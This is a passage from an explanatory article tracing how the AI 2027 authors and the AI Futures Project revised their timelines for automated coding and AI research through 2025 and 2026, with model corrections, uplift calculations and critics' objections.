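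In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods for forecasting the superhuman coder, following suggestions from Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the benchmarks-and-gaps method. In an appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, he estimated that better modelling of diminishing returns accounted for 13 months of the time-horizon delay.

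The revised simulation assumes that each doubling of the total research effort to date produces the same amount of progress. Suppose this total normally doubles every year, and AI then permanently doubles what each researcher gets done. The total eventually becomes twice what it would have been, which puts the company one year ahead of where it would have been without AI. In the original simulation, the company would have gained an extra year of progress every year.

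These corrections and METR's first developer trial had moved Lifland's AGI median to 2033 by July. Kokotajlo's reached the end of 2029 in August.

The biggest change to the model came in December with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the median arrival of a superhuman coder (SC) in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the April model. To explain the difference, the authors set every input to Lifland's median and compared the new model with the old time-horizon method. The old method gave a date of January 2027, and the new model gave December 2031.

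| Cause of the delay | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the SC | 2 years |
| New estimates for time horizons and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The comparison uses the version of the old method that assumes each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. With a constant doubling time, the old method gave September 2028, and the difference was only 3.25 years.

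Part of the two-year effect in the first row comes from diminishing returns. The rest comes from how the old model estimated research speedups in the years before the SC. It assumed that an AI halfway to the SC would provide half of the SC's speedup on a logarithmic scale. If an SC makes research 8.5 times as productive, as Lifland had guessed, an AI halfway there would make it almost 3 times as productive. The new model produces much smaller speedups at that stage. About half of this correction came from fixing a bug, and the other half from a less optimistic assumption.

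Slower-than-expected growth in 80% time horizons accounts for only about 0.6 years of the December delay. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that improvements to its forecasting model had changed its views more than anything it had observed since April, so the delay was mainly a correction of the original forecast.

Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's, because he had never fully trusted the old model. He set his AC median about a year and a half later than the new model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the AC was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

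Several newspapers then reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that these articles compared the most likely year from AI 2027 with a median from the new model. Some articles also presented the result from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

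### How closely was AI following the scenario?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They rated the pace of change in each measure, with 1 meaning as fast as in the scenario. The overall pace was about 0.65.

In AI 2027, coding is automated near the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until the end of 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029 instead of late 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the period from automated coding to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

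The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

Whether METR's 80% time horizon grew as fast as predicted depends on which prediction is used. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, adjusted to match the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors originally published, which contained an error.

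One critic pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the speedup of AI research itself was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. This seriously weakens the 65% figure as a guide to later dates, because the scenario's rapid progress in 2027 depends on that speedup, while revenue and data centres could keep growing without it. The authors had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping research at the start of 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original one for the start.

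By July, new data had raised the estimated overall pace to about 75%. In August, the authors gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At a 75% pace, the AC would arrive around mid-2027.

### The April revision

The first move towards earlier dates came mainly from new measurements. METR had updated its test, and the trend now included Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for the Automated Coder (AC) from three years to one.

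Both forecasters brought their AC medians forward by about a year and a half. They noted that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected, and that Claude Code was already earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to the views of some company researchers they respected, who still expected automated research sooner than the forecasters did.

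### The uplift model

The forecasts still depended on what time horizon an AC would need. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of that horizon was three years and Lifland's was about 125 years. If time horizons doubled steadily every 5.5 months, AIs would reach Lifland's estimate about two and a half years after Kokotajlo's.

In August, Lifland and colleagues therefore added coding uplift and company revenue as alternative ways to forecast when an AC will arrive. They preferred uplift because the amount an AC should speed up coding is clearer than the time horizon it should have. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, which is the extra output due to AI, grows exponentially.

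months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would provide 20x. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects this date.

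| Input | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of the AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC provides 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Current uplift is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The full AI Futures Model gives a median uplift of 32x at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, which its authors thought was slightly too high. The 3.6-month doubling time and the current uplift of 4x come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the 1.04x is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound.

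Changing the assumed current uplift from 1.04x to 4x moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years. The new method has a clearer finishing point than the time-horizon method, but its starting point is still very uncertain.

The full model gives an earlier date with Kokotajlo's settings because it lets growth accelerate. As AI takes over more coding tasks, the remaining ones limit uplift less, and AI also speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, although he had chosen the inputs for all three. He set his final median at November 2027, one month earlier than the model's, because AI had been following the scenario closely.

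His 80% range for the AC was January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast with the group for the first time, gave a range of January 2027 to January 2050. Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60% because he thought it was too confident.

From August, the authors also assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically possible, with no government action to slow it down. They had not been clear about this before, though some of them already assumed it. A deliberate pause would therefore not show that the later forecasts were wrong.

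### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They now expected an SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed even more. His August median for the AC alone was January 2030, and his median for an SAR could not have been earlier, because an SAR must also be an AC.

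METR estimates that the pace of progress doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7x speedup is five months ahead of AI 2027, but that lead depends on how they compare it with the scenario's multiplier. If computing power provides half of normal progress, a 1.7x overall speedup requires AI to make software progress only 2.4 times as fast. The scenario passes that level by March 2027, when Agent-3 gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 4, so by this calculation the lead is less than four months.

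The authors then estimated when an SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Forecast for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the exponential growth in staff's own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
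| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

Research taste has two dates because one calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs and the other does not. Uplift per index point gives December if staff reported their uplift accurately, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. Davidson's model forecasts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone, and an SAR must come before superintelligence.

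The last method gives the earliest date but calls for the most caution. The authors ran the model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. They had considered these runs very unlikely three months earlier. In the median run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, the SAR arrived later because the speedup grew more slowly in those runs.

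Most of the other methods also have a weakness. Staff may exaggerate their uplift. No work at Anthropic had reached full automation by August, so extending the automation trend that far means forecasting a stage with no data. Several methods depend on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent.

The research-taste method is harder to dismiss because it still gives 2027 if models keep improving at their recent pace, whether or not AI caused the acceleration. But it requires AI's research taste to improve as fast as its general ability, and the evidence for that comes mainly from experiments with quick, clear results.

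### Why was the model wrong?

Lifland and colleagues considered whether wrong input values or mistakes in the model's structure could explain their surprise. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Based on the discarded and surviving runs, one possibility is that AI's research taste was already better than the authors had assumed.

Davidson describes a feedback loop in which better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, and that the evidence on the second has changed only a little. The third may also be stronger, because reinforcement learning made AI easier to improve. The more someone doubts that AI's labour caused the acceleration, the more they should suspect that progress itself became easier.

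### Objections to the new forecast

The economist and blogger Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but later argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people had changed their forecasts too quickly. One objection is that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon master every other kind of expert work, since that work may require data from outside AI research. This objection applies to the AI 2027 authors' forecast of TED-AI, but not to their forecast of an SAR.

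Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, twice the usual experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

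That would be enough to explain all the acceleration METR did not attribute to AI, but not much more. If progress doubled and experiment compute contributed 1.24x, the other causes would have to contribute about 1.6x. Tadepalli expects compute to have mattered about as much as AI. Compute and AI would then each have to contribute about 1.4x, which would require about three times the usual experiment compute if extra compute keeps having as strong an effect as in Greenblatt's model.

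The objection about labour is more damaging. In Greenblatt's model, a 1.6x speedup from AI requires researchers to work about seven times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that a company with such researchers would rather lose 98% of them than give up frontier AI. This follows if making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 (7²) times as many people. About 2% of the researchers could then do as much with AI as all of them could without it.

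Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a much smaller speedup. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep frontier agents, which by the same rule means AI makes them only 1.3 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that this would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. But the question compared frontier agents with GPT-5.2, so it left out the help the older model already gave. It also concerned OpenAI, while METR studied Anthropic. The true speedup is probably higher than 1.3x, as Tadepalli accepts, but a sevenfold speedup still seems hard to believe.

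Google DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence. Tadepalli notes that its new models caught up on public benchmarks, although its reported research automation resembled OpenAI's more than what METR described at Anthropic. If AI help had become decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. They may have done so with models they haven't released, since the quality of those models can't be judged from public releases.

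nostalgebraist's alternative, that Anthropic was catching up on training models to reason, would also reduce AI's share of the acceleration. The runs that match a 1.7x AI-driven speedup would then be the wrong ones to keep.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also thinks some people are overreacting, and that much of their change in view should have come months earlier, when the companies were reporting faster progress.

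### Which criticisms changed the authors' minds?

Critics who found specific errors, such as Johnson and titotal, had a clear effect on the forecasts, and so did METR's first developer trial.

A long argument about time horizons affected the forecasts less directly. The authors assumed that horizons would double faster over time, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon. A physicist who commented on the December model replied that an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon. A programmer might do only about ten years of pure coding in a career, so an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already exceed any individual. A steady doubling time would have moved Kokotajlo's AC forecast five years later, to 2034, with his other December settings unchanged.

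The AI Futures Project kept its assumption that growth would accelerate but agreed that a steady trend with a lower required horizon was also reasonable. In August it gave this disagreement as one reason to use uplift instead, since its uplift forecast depends much less on that assumption.

Another reader argued that METR's simple agent software understates what models can do with better tools. The authors thought this concern was valid but too small to add to the model. Lifland uses his own judgement to allow for shortages of training data, because the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms.

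Kokotajlo was least persuaded by claims that current AI lacks something essential. He wrote in December that AI had spent ten years overcoming one supposed limitation after another. He took seriously the objections that AI doesn't keep learning on the job as people do and that it needs far more examples than they do. But he doubted that AI had to overcome either limitation before it could greatly accelerate AI research, and he expected the faster research to help solve both.
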